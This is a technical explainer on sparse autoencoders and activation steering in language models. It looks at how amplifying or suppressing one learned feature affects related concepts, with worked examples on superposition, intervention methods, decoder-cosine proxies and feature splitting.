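# Side Effects on Neighbouring Concepts When One Learned Feature Is Amplified or Suppressed

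## Learned features and the ways to turn them up or down

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to break the internal activity of a larger network, such as a language model, into parts called features that a person can interpret. Many features appear to stand for one concept each, such as "dog" or "gender bias". Each feature has a direction inside the larger model, so researchers can turn it up or down while the model runs and watch how the output changes. This is a form of steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity, without retraining it or changing the prompt. The aim is to change one concept and leave the rest alone, though related concepts sometimes change too.

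### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into an $n$-dimensional vector (a list of $n$ numbers, where $n$ is typically in the thousands). Each layer in turn updates these vectors, and a final step converts them into predictions of the next token. A token's vector at a given layer is called its activation. The running vector that the layers read from and write to is called the residual stream, and most of the SAEs discussed here work on it near the middle of a model.

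Work on features starts from the assumption that concepts correspond to directions in this space. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, gives the example of an unfinished sentence, "The keys on the table". One can read a concept from the activation by testing whether some direction predicts that the subject is plural. One can also write the concept by adding a vector to the activation, and see whether "are" becomes more likely than "is". The two operations need not use the same vector.

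If the assumption holds for every concept, the activation $x$ at a given token is roughly a weighted sum of concept directions, $x \approx \sum_i a_i v_i$, where $a_i$ is the strength of concept $i$ on that token. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) find good support for a weaker version in which only some concepts work this way. They treat the assumption as a useful approximation because other concepts seem to need several dimensions or a nonlinear description.

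Models seem to handle far more concepts than they have dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Elhage, Hume and colleagues, used small artificial networks to show how this can happen. When each concept was absent from most inputs, the trained networks stored more concepts than they had dimensions, with some interference between them. This is called superposition.

Superposition forces directions to overlap. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for at most $n$ directions at right angles to one another, so once there are more concepts than that, some pairs must lean towards or away from each other. The inner product of two directions of length 1 measures the overlap: 0 for a right angle, 1 for identical directions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, review a result called the Welch bound, which says how small the largest overlap can possibly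 be when $m$ directions share $n$ dimensions:

$$\max_{i \neq j} |\langle v_i, v_j \rangle| \;\geq\; \sqrt{\frac{m-n}{n(m-1)}}$$

For a million directions in 4,096 dimensions, this overlap comes to about 0.016, which is small, but no arrangement of the directions can remove it. A model can represent so many concepts because, as Levine explains, the number of directions that fit into a space with every overlap below some small fixed value grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

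The cost is easiest to see in two dimensions. Levine places five features at the corners of a regular pentagon, so that neighbouring directions are 72° apart. If features 1 and 2 are both present at strength 1, reading along the direction of feature 1 gives 1.31. The extra 0.31 is the overlap with feature 2. With only feature 1 present, the reading is exactly 1. In general, a reading along direction $v_i$ (again of length 1) is

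$$\langle v_i, x \rangle = a_i + \sum_{j \neq i} \langle v_i, v_j \rangle\, a_j$$

and the sum on the right stays small as long as few concepts are present at once. When many are present, it can do real damage. Shi and colleagues work through three directions at 120° in a plane. Any one feature alone can be read back perfectly if negative readings count as zero. But if all three are present in equal strength, the vectors cancel, and the activation looks exactly as if nothing were there.

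Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. The main evidence for it was that single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, but Barez and colleagues point out that this can also happen in networks with enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Nobody hands researchers the list of directions along with a trained model. They have to infer it from recorded activations, working out both the directions and how strongly each one is present on each token. An SAE attempts this in two steps. An encoder turns the activation into a longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and a decoder tries to rebuild the activation from that list. In the standard form that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs, take as their starting point:

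$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

$$\text{loss} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The number $f_i(x)$ is the activation of feature $i$ on this token, and the feature is active when this number is above zero. The vector $d_i$ is the feature's decoder direction, which the feature contributes to the rebuilt activation $\hat{x}$. So each feature has one vector for reading (its row of $W_{\text{enc}}$) and another for writing ($d_i$).

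The loss trades off two terms. The reconstruction error falls as $\hat{x}$ gets closer to the original, and the sparsity penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, falls as features become weaker or inactive. The penalty sums the sizes of the activations because a count of active features has no usable gradient for training. This sum also pushes down features that should be strongly active, an effect known as shrinkage. The decoder directions usually have a fixed length of 1, since training could otherwise lower the penalty without making the features sparser, by making every activation tiny and every direction long.

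Width and L0 describe the result. Width is the number of features in the dictionary, and it limits how finely the SAE can divide up what the model represents. L0 is the average number of features active on one token, or how many pieces each activation is split into. Raising $\lambda$ lowers L0. A higher L0 usually means a more accurate reconstruction but more pieces to interpret. Accurate reconstruction with a low L0 does not guarantee a useful dictionary. Karvonen and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE with an L0 of 1 could reconstruct everything perfectly by giving every activation its own feature, which would explain nothing.

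The width and sparsity of SAEs vary widely in practice. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs with roughly 4,000 to 65,000 features and L0 between 20 and 1,000, while earlier work had found the most readable features at an L0 of 20 to 200. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) used much larger dictionaries, of about 1, 4 and 34 million features, for Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations. However, a dictionary's size can overstate how many features it uses, since about 65% of the features in the largest one never fired in a sample of ten million tokens.

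Several designs keep this basic structure and change how training arrives at sparse features:

- The ReLU SAE is the version above, with a penalty on the size of the activations.
- The TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest encoder outputs on each token and sets the others to zero, so the designer chooses L0 directly.
- The JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each feature and zeroes anything below it, while values above the threshold pass through unchanged.
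- The Matryoshka SAE nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones and trains each of them to rebuild the activation on its own.

Learned features have no names, so researchers usually guess a feature's concept from the texts on which it fires most strongly. The resulting label often fits some activations better than others. For example, one feature in Claude 3 Sonnet fired most strongly on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, and more weakly on similar bridges, other monuments and nearby tourist attractions. Templeton and colleagues used another model, Claude 3 Opus, to grade how well this feature and three other hand-picked ones matched their labels, using about a thousand activations of each. Strong activations fitted the labels very well, and weak ones less so.

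### Interventions on a single feature

Suppose a researcher wants feature $i$ to have the value $c$ on some token. Templeton and colleagues first split the activation into the SAE's reconstruction and whatever the SAE missed, $x = \hat{x} + e$. They then replace $f_i(x)$ with $c$ inside the reconstruction, add $e$ back untouched, and let the later layers run on the result. They do this at every token position. Forcing a feature to a chosen value in this way is clamping. All the other features cancel out of the arithmetic, which leaves

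$$x' = x + (c - f_i(x))\, d_i$$

The common interventions are this formula with different choices of $c$, plus one simpler method that ignores the feature's current value:

- Adding the direction: $x' = x + \alpha\, d_i$. Every token gets the same push, $\alpha$.
- Clamping high: $x' = x + (c - f_i(x))\, d_i$ with a large positive $c$. Each token gets whatever push brings the feature up to $c$.
- Setting to zero: $x' = x - f_i(x)\, d_i$. This removes the feature's own contribution and nothing more.
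- Clamping negative: $x' = x + (c - f_i(x))\, d_i$ with $c$ below zero. The encoder can never produce a negative value, so this goes past removing the feature and pushes the activation the opposite way.
- Acting only when the feature is active: $x' = x + (c - f_i(x))\, d_i$ if $f_i(x) > 0$, and $x' = x$ otherwise.

Karvonen and colleagues use the last method, with a negative $c$, to test unlearning, the removal of chosen knowledge from a trained model while keeping the rest. They look for features that fire more often on biology texts than on ordinary ones, and clamp those features to negative values wherever they fire.

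Adding the error $e$ back matters because SAEs are imperfect. If a researcher passed $\hat{x}$ to the later layers in place of $x$, the model would lose everything the SAE had missed, and its behaviour could change even if no feature had been edited. Karvonen and colleagues measure this damage by making that swap and checking how much worse the model becomes at predicting the next token. Keeping $e$ ensures that the edit to the feature is the only change. Researchers can also leave $e$ out of both runs and compare the edited reconstruction with the unedited one, so that the same loss affects both. Comparing an edited reconstruction with the original model would mix the effect of the edit with the effect of the SAE's errors. When the goal is suppression, however, keeping $e$ means that any part of the concept the SAE failed to capture reaches the later layers intact.

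A small example shows how differently these methods behave. A feature for "dog" has a decoder direction of length 1, and its activation is 0 on a sentence about tax law and 2 on a sentence about puppies. The table shows how far each intervention moves the model's activation vector along that direction.

| Intervention | Tax sentence (feature at 0) | Puppy sentence (feature at 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Add 3 times the direction | +3 | +3 |
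| Clamp to 3 | +3 | +1 |
| Set to zero | 0 | −2 |
| Clamp to −3 | −3 | −5 |
| Clamp to −3 only when active | 0 | −5 |

Setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing, so the tax sentence goes through the model exactly as before. Adding the direction always moves the activation, even on sentences that have nothing to do with dogs. Unconditional clamping also moves it, unless the feature already has the chosen value. Zeroing is therefore the mildest way to suppress a feature, but also the most likely to leave the concept in place if other features carry it. Karvonen and colleagues chose zeroing for two of their tests because it removes a concept completely only if the researcher has found every feature that represents it.

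The effect also depends on how strongly the feature is turned up or down. Templeton and colleagues measured strength in multiples of the feature's highest observed activation in the SAE's training data. They typically tried values from −10 to 10, and usually had to go outside the feature's natural range to get an interesting effect. They guessed that a concept normally activates several related features together, so changing only one requires a larger change. At around 100 times the maximum in either direction, the model tended to break down and, for instance, repeat one token forever. Within the workable range, turning the same feature either up or down could change the model's output. Clamping a feature for errors in code to 3 times its maximum made the model invent an error message for a correct program. Clamping it to −5 times its maximum on a program with a real bug made the model print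 the output that a correct version would have given.

The best-known case is *Golden Gate Claude*, a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with the Golden Gate Bridge feature turned up. Anthropic put it online for 24 hours in May 2024. When a user asked how to spend ten dollars, it suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Anthropic described the edit as "a precise, surgical change", and the demonstration could easily give the impression that each feature controls a single concept.

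## What counts as a neighbouring concept and what counts as a side effect

Anyone could see that Golden Gate Claude brought the bridge into answers about money. It is harder to see whether amplifying the bridge feature also changed how the model handled other bridges or other San Francisco landmarks. To find out, a researcher has to decide which concepts to test and which changes to count as faults. Suppose a researcher suppresses a "dog" feature and then tests "animal", "poodle", "cat", "leash" and "spreadsheet". All except "spreadsheet" seem close to "dog", but they are close in different ways, and the suppression should not affect them all alike.

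### Five ways of being close

Two concepts, or the features that stand for them, can be neighbours in any of these senses:

- Similar meaning: a person, or a language model doing the person's job, judges the two to be alike, as with "dog" and "cat".
- Hierarchy: one concept is a kind of the other, or both are kinds of the same thing. "Animal" is the parent of "dog", "poodle" is a child and "cat" is a sibling.
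- Firing on the same text: the two features tend to be active on the same tokens or in the same passages. "Leash" is probably close to "dog" in this sense, although a leash is nothing like a dog.
- Decoder cosine: the two decoder directions have a large inner product, so they point in similar ways.
- Overlap in later layers: changing either feature has similar effects on what the rest of the model computes.

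Meaning and hierarchy are relations between concepts, so a researcher can look them up without opening the model. Firing, cosine and later overlap depend on the particular model and SAE. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, define all three as cosines:

$$\text{decoder} = \langle d_i, d_j \rangle \qquad \text{firing} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f_i f_j]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[f_i^2]\,\mathbb{E}[f_j^2]}} \qquad \text{later effect} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\langle e_i, e_j \rangle}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert e_i \rVert^2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert e_j \rVert^2}}$$

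Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over inputs, and $e_i$ is the change in the model's output when a researcher removes feature $i$'s contribution.

Features that are close in one sense may not be close in another. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that two features can have a decoder cosine of 1 and a firing similarity of 0, or the reverse, even in an SAE that reconstructs every activation perfectly. For example, a dictionary might have one feature for "dog" in fiction and another for "dog" in veterinary advice. If both add the same direction, their cosine is 1 even though they never fire together. The activations of a "dog" feature and a "leash" feature could also rise and fall together while their directions are at right angles.

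Trained SAEs are usually less extreme than this. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compared two dictionaries for the small model GPT-2. Among pairs of features with a decoder cosine above 0.5, the cosine accounted for 87% of the variation in firing similarity. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) used several measures of how features fire together, and found with each one a group of code and mathematics features that also lay in one region of activation space.

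The link between cosine and meaning is looser. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) compared the cosines of 95,206 feature pairs from 136 SAEs with the similarity of the descriptions that a language model had written for the two features in each pair. The correlation was positive in 130 of the SAEs, but the median rank correlation was only about 0.43, so cosine is a useful hint about meaning with many exceptions. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that models tend to represent unrelated concepts by vectors almost at right angles.

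Words a few steps apart in a hierarchy of concepts also tend to appear near each other in text more often than words further apart. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) shows this using WordNet, a database that records which English nouns name kinds of which others, and proves that this pattern alone can produce a tree-like arrangement of word vectors. "Leash" is an exception, since it appears near "dog" but is on a different branch of WordNet.

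The features of an SAE may not follow the tree. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treated each concept as a set of tokens and matched it to the smallest feature that fired on at least 70% of them. Its main test used spelling, where the hierarchy is exact because every word that starts with "st" also starts with "s". Of 58,104 such nested pairs in SAEs for the language model Gemma-2-2B, only 0.8% had features that were nested in the same way. In 39%, parent and child shared one feature. Spelling is an unusual kind of hierarchy, but the same mismatch appeared with meaning. Weekdays had their own features, which often were not nested inside the feature for "time". A researcher who wants to test the children of "dog" therefore can't assume that their features are nested inside the feature for "dog".

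### Entailed, associated and accidental changes

If a model can no longer represent dogs, it must also lose the concept of a poodle, because every poodle is a dog. This change is entailed, and the suppression would be incomplete without it. The word "leash" will probably become rarer, because the model now writes less about dogs. This change is associated, because it follows from which words tend to appear together in text rather than from what they mean. If the model also gets worse at answering questions about cats, that change is accidental, because removing the concept of dogs did not require it.

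A side effect (or off-target effect) is a change in a concept or ability that the researcher did not intend and that the intended change does not entail. The damage to "cat" is therefore a side effect, but the loss of "poodle" is not. The drop in "leash" is also a side effect, though some of it is expected in a model that has stopped writing about dogs.

Simple arithmetic can estimate how much change to expect. If 10% of a model's stories mention dogs, and a leash appears in 20% of those and in 1% of the rest, then leashes appear in 2.9% of all stories. If the model replaces its dog stories with ordinary ones, that figure should fall to 1%, and the whole drop is associated. If it falls to 0.2%, the model also writes about leashes less often in stories without dogs, and the extra 0.8 points are accidental. A model retrained without the dog texts would be a better reference than this arithmetic,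 but would require much more compute.

Which neighbouring concepts must change also depends on whether the intervention amplifies or suppresses the feature. For example, removing all dogs removes all poodles but leaves other animals, while adding dogs adds animals but not necessarily poodles.

| Concept | Relation to "dog" | Suppressing "dog" | Amplifying "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poodle | Child | Must disappear (entailed) | May become more common (associated) |
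| Animal | Parent | May become rarer, but other animals stay (associated) | Must become more common (entailed) |
| Leash | Shares its texts | Becomes rarer (associated) | Becomes more common (associated) |
| Cat | Sibling | Any loss of ability is accidental | Any loss of ability is accidental |
| Spreadsheet | None | Any change is accidental | Any change is accidental |

Research on knowledge editing, which changes single facts inside a model, ran into the same problem earlier. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, use "ripple effects" for the other facts that have to change after an edit. If an editor gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Prince must also become that person's sibling, while Prince's mother must stay the same. The editing methods they tested often changed the target fact but failed to update the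 facts that follow from it. But *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) uses the same term for a side effect that editing methods should eliminate completely. Cohen and colleagues have the better case when one fact follows from another, because changing only the first would make the model contradict itself, as would removing the concept of dogs but keeping poodles.

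Many consequences are only probable. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, give the example of learning that an animal is a vertebrate. This should change one's estimate of whether it is venomous, but it is hard to say by how much. They also imagine telling a model that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. Both could be American, Canadian, or from somewhere else, and the edit doesn't determine which.

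Testing only unrelated concepts, such as "spreadsheet", avoids these difficulties because any change in them is clearly a fault. *SAE++* (2026), which steered the captions that a model wrote for images, checked 20 such concepts. Steering changed the judgment of whether a concept was present in a caption in at most 0.5% of cases. This suggests that steering had little effect on distant concepts, although most of them rarely appeared in captions to begin with, so suppression had little to remove. The result doesn't show how steering affected closely related concepts.

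### A hard case: political views

Suppose a researcher amplifies a feature labelled "conservative" until the model's answers favour lower taxes, and its answers on immigration also move to the right. Researchers who steered political features have measured answers on several issues to detect such shifts. Is the shift on immigration an error?

If steering changes a model's view on taxes and its view on immigration shifts too, whether the second shift counts as a side effect depends partly on what the feature changed. Hase and colleagues ask whether a language model holds one set of beliefs or expresses the beliefs of different speakers depending on the context. If steering has made the model write as a different speaker, its view on immigration would naturally shift, because people who want lower taxes often want less immigration too. If the researcher meant to change only the view on taxes,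 the shift on immigration is a side effect. Wanting lower taxes does not entail wanting less immigration, since a person can consistently want both lower taxes and open borders.

The researcher therefore has to state, before looking at the results, whether the target is "a more conservative speaker" or "a more conservative view on taxes". Otherwise any spread to other issues can be passed off as intended. Survey data can then help in judging the size of the spread. Suppose people who differ by one point on taxes differ on average by 0.4 points on immigration. If the model moves by 1 point on taxes and 0.4 on immigration, it has reproduced the human association, and the shift on immigration is intended under the first target but a side effect under the second. If it moves by 0.9 on immigration instead, the extra 0.5 is a fault under either target. The choice of survey matters because the two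 issues may be associated in one country and not in another.

### Estimating the size of a side effect

A little calculus gives a rough idea of how far an intervention will move another concept. Let $R(x)$ be any number that the later layers compute from the activation $x$, such as the strength of a later feature for "cat". Call this a readout. Its gradient $\nabla R(x)$ is the vector that shows how sensitive the readout is to a small push in each direction. Adding $\alpha$ times the direction $d$ changes the readout by

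$$R(x + \alpha d) - R(x) = \int_0^{\alpha} \langle \nabla R(x + s d),\, d \rangle \, ds$$

This is exact if $R$ is smooth: it adds up the sensitivity along the whole path of the push. If the gradient hardly changes along the way, one can treat it as constant and take it out of the integral. This leaves the first-order estimate:

$$R(x + \alpha d) - R(x) \;\approx\; \alpha\, \langle \nabla R(x),\, d \rangle \;=\; \alpha\, \lVert \nabla R(x) \rVert \cos\theta$$

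where $d$ has length 1 and $\theta$ is the angle between the push and the gradient. For clamping, $\alpha$ is the distance between the feature's current value and the chosen one.

A push of strength 8 moves a neighbouring concept's readout by 8 × 0.25 = 2.0 if the readout's gradient has length 1 and its cosine with the push is 0.25. For two random directions in $n$ dimensions, the cosine is typically about $1/\sqrt{n}$ in size. Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions, so this is 1/48, or about 0.02, and the same push moves a random concept's readout by about 0.17, a twelfth as far. Many small movements can still add up. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, measures this "collateral spread" by counting the later features that move by more than a threshold, mainly 0.05. With gradients of length 1, a typical random readout would stay under that threshold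 at strength 1 and pass it at strength 8.

The estimate also depends on which direction stands for "dog", because two reasonable choices can have opposite effects on "cat". *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (Shang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) represented each concept by the average of its examples' vectors, without using an SAE. On average, a child and its parent had a cosine of 0.72. The difference between them ("dog" minus "animal") was at right angles to the parent, and the differences for two siblings had a cosine of about −0.30. If "dog" and "cat" follow these averages and have equally long vectors, the cosine between them is about 0.37. A push of −8 along "dog" then lowers a reading along "animal" by 5.8 and a reading along "cat" by 3.0. The same push along "dog" minus "animal" leaves the "animal" reading unchanged and raises the "cat"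 reading by about 1.7.

The estimate gets less accurate as the push gets stronger, because the leading error grows with $\alpha^2$. Doubling the strength doubles the estimated change but roughly quadruples the error. Duan uses the approximation only to motivate a choice of predictors, such as how crowded the decoder directions are around a feature, and relies on experiments to show which ones work.

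### Why the decoder cosine is only a proxy

Computing the gradient requires running the model on each text and choosing a readout. Researchers usually use the cosine between two decoder directions instead, because it needs only the SAE's weights. But the direction that the "cat" feature adds to the activation can differ from the direction that later layers respond to when they compute something about cats.

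An SAE reads and writes each feature with different vectors. A push along $d_{\text{dog}}$ changes the input to the "cat" feature by $\alpha$ times the inner product of $d_{\text{dog}}$ with the encoder's row for "cat", regardless of the decoder direction of "cat". *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that a feature can have the right decoder direction and still almost never fire, because competing features become active instead.

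Later layers can also give different directions the same effect. If a readout adds the first two coordinates of the activation, equal pushes along (1, 0) and (0, 1) change it by the same amount, although the cosine between them is 0. Suvorikova and colleagues show that this can happen to a model's whole output. When the later layers are linear, the similarity of two features' effects equals their firing similarity times the cosine between their decoder directions, measured after those layers have transformed them rather than before.

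Finally, the gradient changes from one text to the next, while the decoder direction stays fixed. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed each feature from Gemma-2-2B in many contexts and compared the resulting changes in next-token scores. They used features involved in recalling which country a city is in, which seem like good candidates for a steady effect. Yet among features with enough usable contexts to judge, the changes pointed in a consistent direction for only 5 of 7,715 in a ReLU SAE, 14 of 1,167 in a TopK SAE and 6 of 1,750 in a Matryoshka SAE.

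Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, looked for cases in Pythia-160M, a small language model, where an existing feature and a feature in a layer's update together predicted a target feature in that layer's output. When they removed the update feature, the target changed by at least two standard deviations in 38,125 cases. In 88.0% of these, the existing feature and the update feature both had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with the target. In a partial run on the larger Gemma-3-4B, the figure was 53.6%.

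This is weaker evidence against the cosine than it may sound. A cosine of 0.5 is far below the cut-off but much higher than the 0.02 of a random pair, and many of the strong cases had moderate cosines between the update feature and the target. When that cosine was at least 0.7, removal had a strong effect in 70.2% of cases, compared with 14.5% overall. A high cosine is therefore a good reason to expect a side effect, but a low cosine does not reliably rule one out.

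### Three sources of side effects, and a check for each

Suppose suppressing the "dog" feature makes the model worse at cats. The cause may be the SAE, if its "dog" direction includes part of "cat" or leaves out part of "dog". The model itself may use overlapping directions or shared components for the two animals, in which case even a perfect SAE would not separate them. Or the suppression may have been strong enough to damage the model in general.

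To test whether a faulty SAE dictionary caused the damage to "cat", a researcher can repeat the experiment with another dictionary trained on the same model. Both interventions must reduce "dog" by the same amount, since a weaker one would damage "cat" less anyway. If the damage disappears, the first dictionary caused it. If the damage remains, the first dictionary may still be the cause, because two dictionaries trained with the same method may have the same flaw.

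Matching features between SAEs is also difficult. Suvorikova and colleagues compared SAEs that differed only in their random starting values, and matched features by how they fired. In one SAE, 98.75% of the activity of a feature for words like "mom" and "dad" matched a single feature in another SAE, but this accounted for only 54.76% of the other feature's activity.

A supervised direction can be computed without an SAE. The researcher takes the average activation on labelled sentences about dogs and subtracts the average on comparable sentences without them. If suppressing this direction still hurts "cat", the more likely cause is overlap between the concepts in the model itself. The direction depends on the choice of comparison sentences. If they are about tax law, it will include much of "animal" and probably some of "leash". If they are about other animals, it will be closer to "dog"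 minus "animal", which had the opposite effect on "cat" in the estimate above.

The control for damage from pushing too hard is a random direction of equal size. It will seldom line up with any particular readout, so most of the harm it does comes from the size of the push. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) used a stricter control, replacing random directions with real but unrelated features. A strong negative push on three chosen features made the model produce placeholder text in 7 of 72 samples. Pushes of almost the same size on five unrelated sets of three features never did so in 360 samples, but they made the output degenerate in 8% to 54% of samples, compared with 4% for the chosen features. The placeholder text was therefore specific to the chosen features, but the degenerate output was not, and without the control a reader could easily have blamed the concept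 for both.

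## Feature splitting: one concept spread over several features

Feature splitting, in which a concept has several features instead of one, can cause trouble even when each feature in a dictionary is easy to interpret. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) gives the example of base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. A small SAE had one feature for base64, while a larger SAE had separate features for its digits, its letters and base64 that encodes ordinary text. In the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, one "San Francisco" feature at a width of 1 million split into two at 4 million and eleven at 34 million.

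Zhang and colleagues define splitting by treating each feature as the set of inputs on which it fires. A broad feature $\theta$ has split into $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_r$ if

$$\theta \approx \theta_1 \cup \dots \cup \theta_r \qquad \text{and} \qquad \theta_j \cap \theta_l \approx \emptyset \;\text{ for } j \neq l$$

Together the fragments cover the concept, and they barely overlap, because overlapping fragments would fire together and make the SAE less sparse.

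Suvorikova and colleagues use a stricter, idealised version. If the broad feature has activation $z(x)$ and direction $d$, each fragment has activation $z(x)$ on its own share of the inputs and 0 elsewhere, and all the fragments have the same direction $d$, so the reconstruction doesn't change. The earlier pair of "dog" features, one for fiction and one for veterinary advice, is a perfect split in this sense. A perfect split differs from feature absorption, in which a general feature remains but doesn't activate on inputs where a more specific feature represents the concept.

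### Why wider and sparser dictionaries split more

Suppose a model represents a word's first letter separately from whether that letter is a capital. An SAE could use 26 features for the letters and 2 for the case, with two features active on each word. Or it could use 52 features such as "lowercase L" and "uppercase L", with only one active on each word. Both sets of features can reconstruct the activations perfectly. The second set is larger, so a wider SAE is more likely to have room for it. It also has a lower L0, so pressure for sparsity favours it.

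The penalty in a standard ReLU SAE also favours one combined feature over two separate ones. If the letter and case directions are at right angles and each has strength 1, two separate features add 2 to the penalty. A single feature pointing halfway between them needs an activation of only $\sqrt{2}$, so it adds about 1.41.

Training a sparse dictionary can split a concept that the model represents as a single concept. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* argues that sparse dictionary learning "cannot help splitting hierarchies", so a split is not evidence that the model lacks the general concept. Shi and colleagues add that a split can score better on the training objective even if the data contain no finer concepts that match the fragments.

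### Finding the fragments

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, detected splits with k-sparse probing. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a concept from a model's activations, and a k-sparse probe may use only $k$ of the SAE's features. They gave Gemma-2-2B a word and asked for its first letter, then recorded the activations on that word. For each letter, they trained a probe on all the features, with a penalty that favoured using few of them. They then ranked the features by their weight in this probe and trained a new probe on the top $k$ features for each $k$ from 1 to 15.

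They scored each probe by its F1, which combines precision (how many of the words it picks really start with the letter) and recall (how many of the words that start with the letter it picks):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The test counts an added feature as another fragment if it raises F1 by more than 0.03. In an SAE with about 16,000 features and an L0 of 105, adding a second feature to the probe raised F1 sharply for "L" but barely changed it for "N". One of the two "L" features fires on lowercase letters and the other on uppercase.

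Chanin and colleagues chose the threshold after seeing that clear splits raised F1 by 0.05 to 0.1. If the first feature never fires on a wrong word but misses 10% of the right ones, its F1 is 0.947, and a second feature that catches the rest adds 0.053. If the first feature misses 18%, the second adds about 0.1. A fragment that covers less than about 6% of the concept would fall below the threshold even under these ideal conditions, so the test can miss small fragments that would also have to be suppressed to remove the concept completely.

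In SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 features, first-letter concepts split across several features more often when L0 was lower. This fits the explanation above, although first letters are an unusually clear-cut set of concepts.

### Concepts that need several dimensions

Some concepts would need several features even in a perfect dictionary. The days of the week, for example, form a loop inside some language models, and no single direction can represent a position on a loop. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied such concepts in Llama-3.1-8B, including years, temperatures and colours. They call the curved shape that a concept's values trace out a manifold, and distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent one:

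- Capture: a small, fixed group of features fires on every value of the concept, and their relative strengths give the position. A loop in a plane needs about two directions.
- Shattering: each feature covers one stretch of the shape, and features for different stretches rarely fire together.
- Dilution: many features cover overlapping stretches, and no small group accounts for the whole.

In an ideal split, all the fragments point in the same direction, and one feature could replace them. Shattering closely resembles a split, but its fragments point in different directions because the concept itself has more than one direction.

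Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs of five designs and found that they mostly diluted these concepts. Reconstruction kept improving as features were added, well past the number of dimensions the concept needed. To represent calendar years, most of the SAEs used some features that fired on a particular final digit and others that carried information about the decade.

This helps to explain why turning up one feature can work badly. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1. Adding Thursday's direction to a Wednesday activation gives a point in the direction halfway between the two days, but 1.8 times as far from the centre as either, where the model's activations do not normally fall. Reaching Thursday requires removing Wednesday's direction while adding Thursday's. When Bhalla and colleagues moved activations gradually from the average for one value to the average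 for another, the model's output changed smoothly. They suggest that leaving the region where activations normally fall also explains earlier failures to steer with single features, but in their own experiments they steered between averages, so they did not test this directly.

Finding all the features of a concept that is split over several is hard. Researchers took the three most relevant features each for colours, days and temperatures, and tested which measures of similarity would sort the nine into the right groups. Decoder cosine failed, while measures of which features fire together, or avoid firing together, worked better. Nine features are a small test, but a researcher who looks for a concept's features by cosine alone could easily miss some.

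### What splitting does to an intervention

Suppose three features represent the concept "dog". "Dogs in stories" fires on 40 of 100 sentences about dogs, "dog breeds" on another 30, and "caring for a pet" on the last 30. The pet-care feature also fires on 30 of 100 sentences about cats. The table shows how many sentences change when a researcher sets some of these features to zero.

| Features set to zero | Dog sentences changed | Cat sentences changed |
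|---|---|---|
| Dogs in stories | 40 | 0 |
| Dogs in stories, dog breeds | 70 | 0 |
| All three | 100 | 30 |

Zeroing only the story feature appears to have little effect. If the test consists of questions about breeds, zeroing it has no effect, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the model makes little use of the concept. Zeroing all three features removes "dog" completely, but removing it from the last 30 dog sentences also affects 30 cat sentences. This side effect appears only when the third feature is zeroed, so a test of one or two features would have missed it.

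Clamping the two clean features more strongly doesn't solve the problem. Clamping them only when they are active still misses the pet-care sentences, and clamping them on every token also affects sentences about cats and tax law.

Amplifying a fragment causes a different problem, because real fragments usually include some of what makes them specific. In the idealised split, all fragments share a direction, so amplifying any of them amplifies the whole concept. But if "lowercase L" points halfway between "L" and "lowercase", a push of 4 along it moves the model by 2.8 towards "L" and by 2.8 towards lowercase letters in general. Splitting the push equally between "lowercase L" and "uppercase L" still moves it by 2.8 towards "L", but by only 1.4 towards each case. Amplifying several fragments can therefore make the result less narrow, as long as none of them belongs partly to another concept.

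*Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) compared the two options in a small experiment that tried to make a model consider other readings of an ambiguous question. Steering with the single best-matching feature had a substantial effect on 10 of 33 prompts, and steering with a group of five features had a substantial effect on 16. Both had at least some effect on 20. The experiment measured only the intended change, so it does not show whether the larger group also had more side effects.

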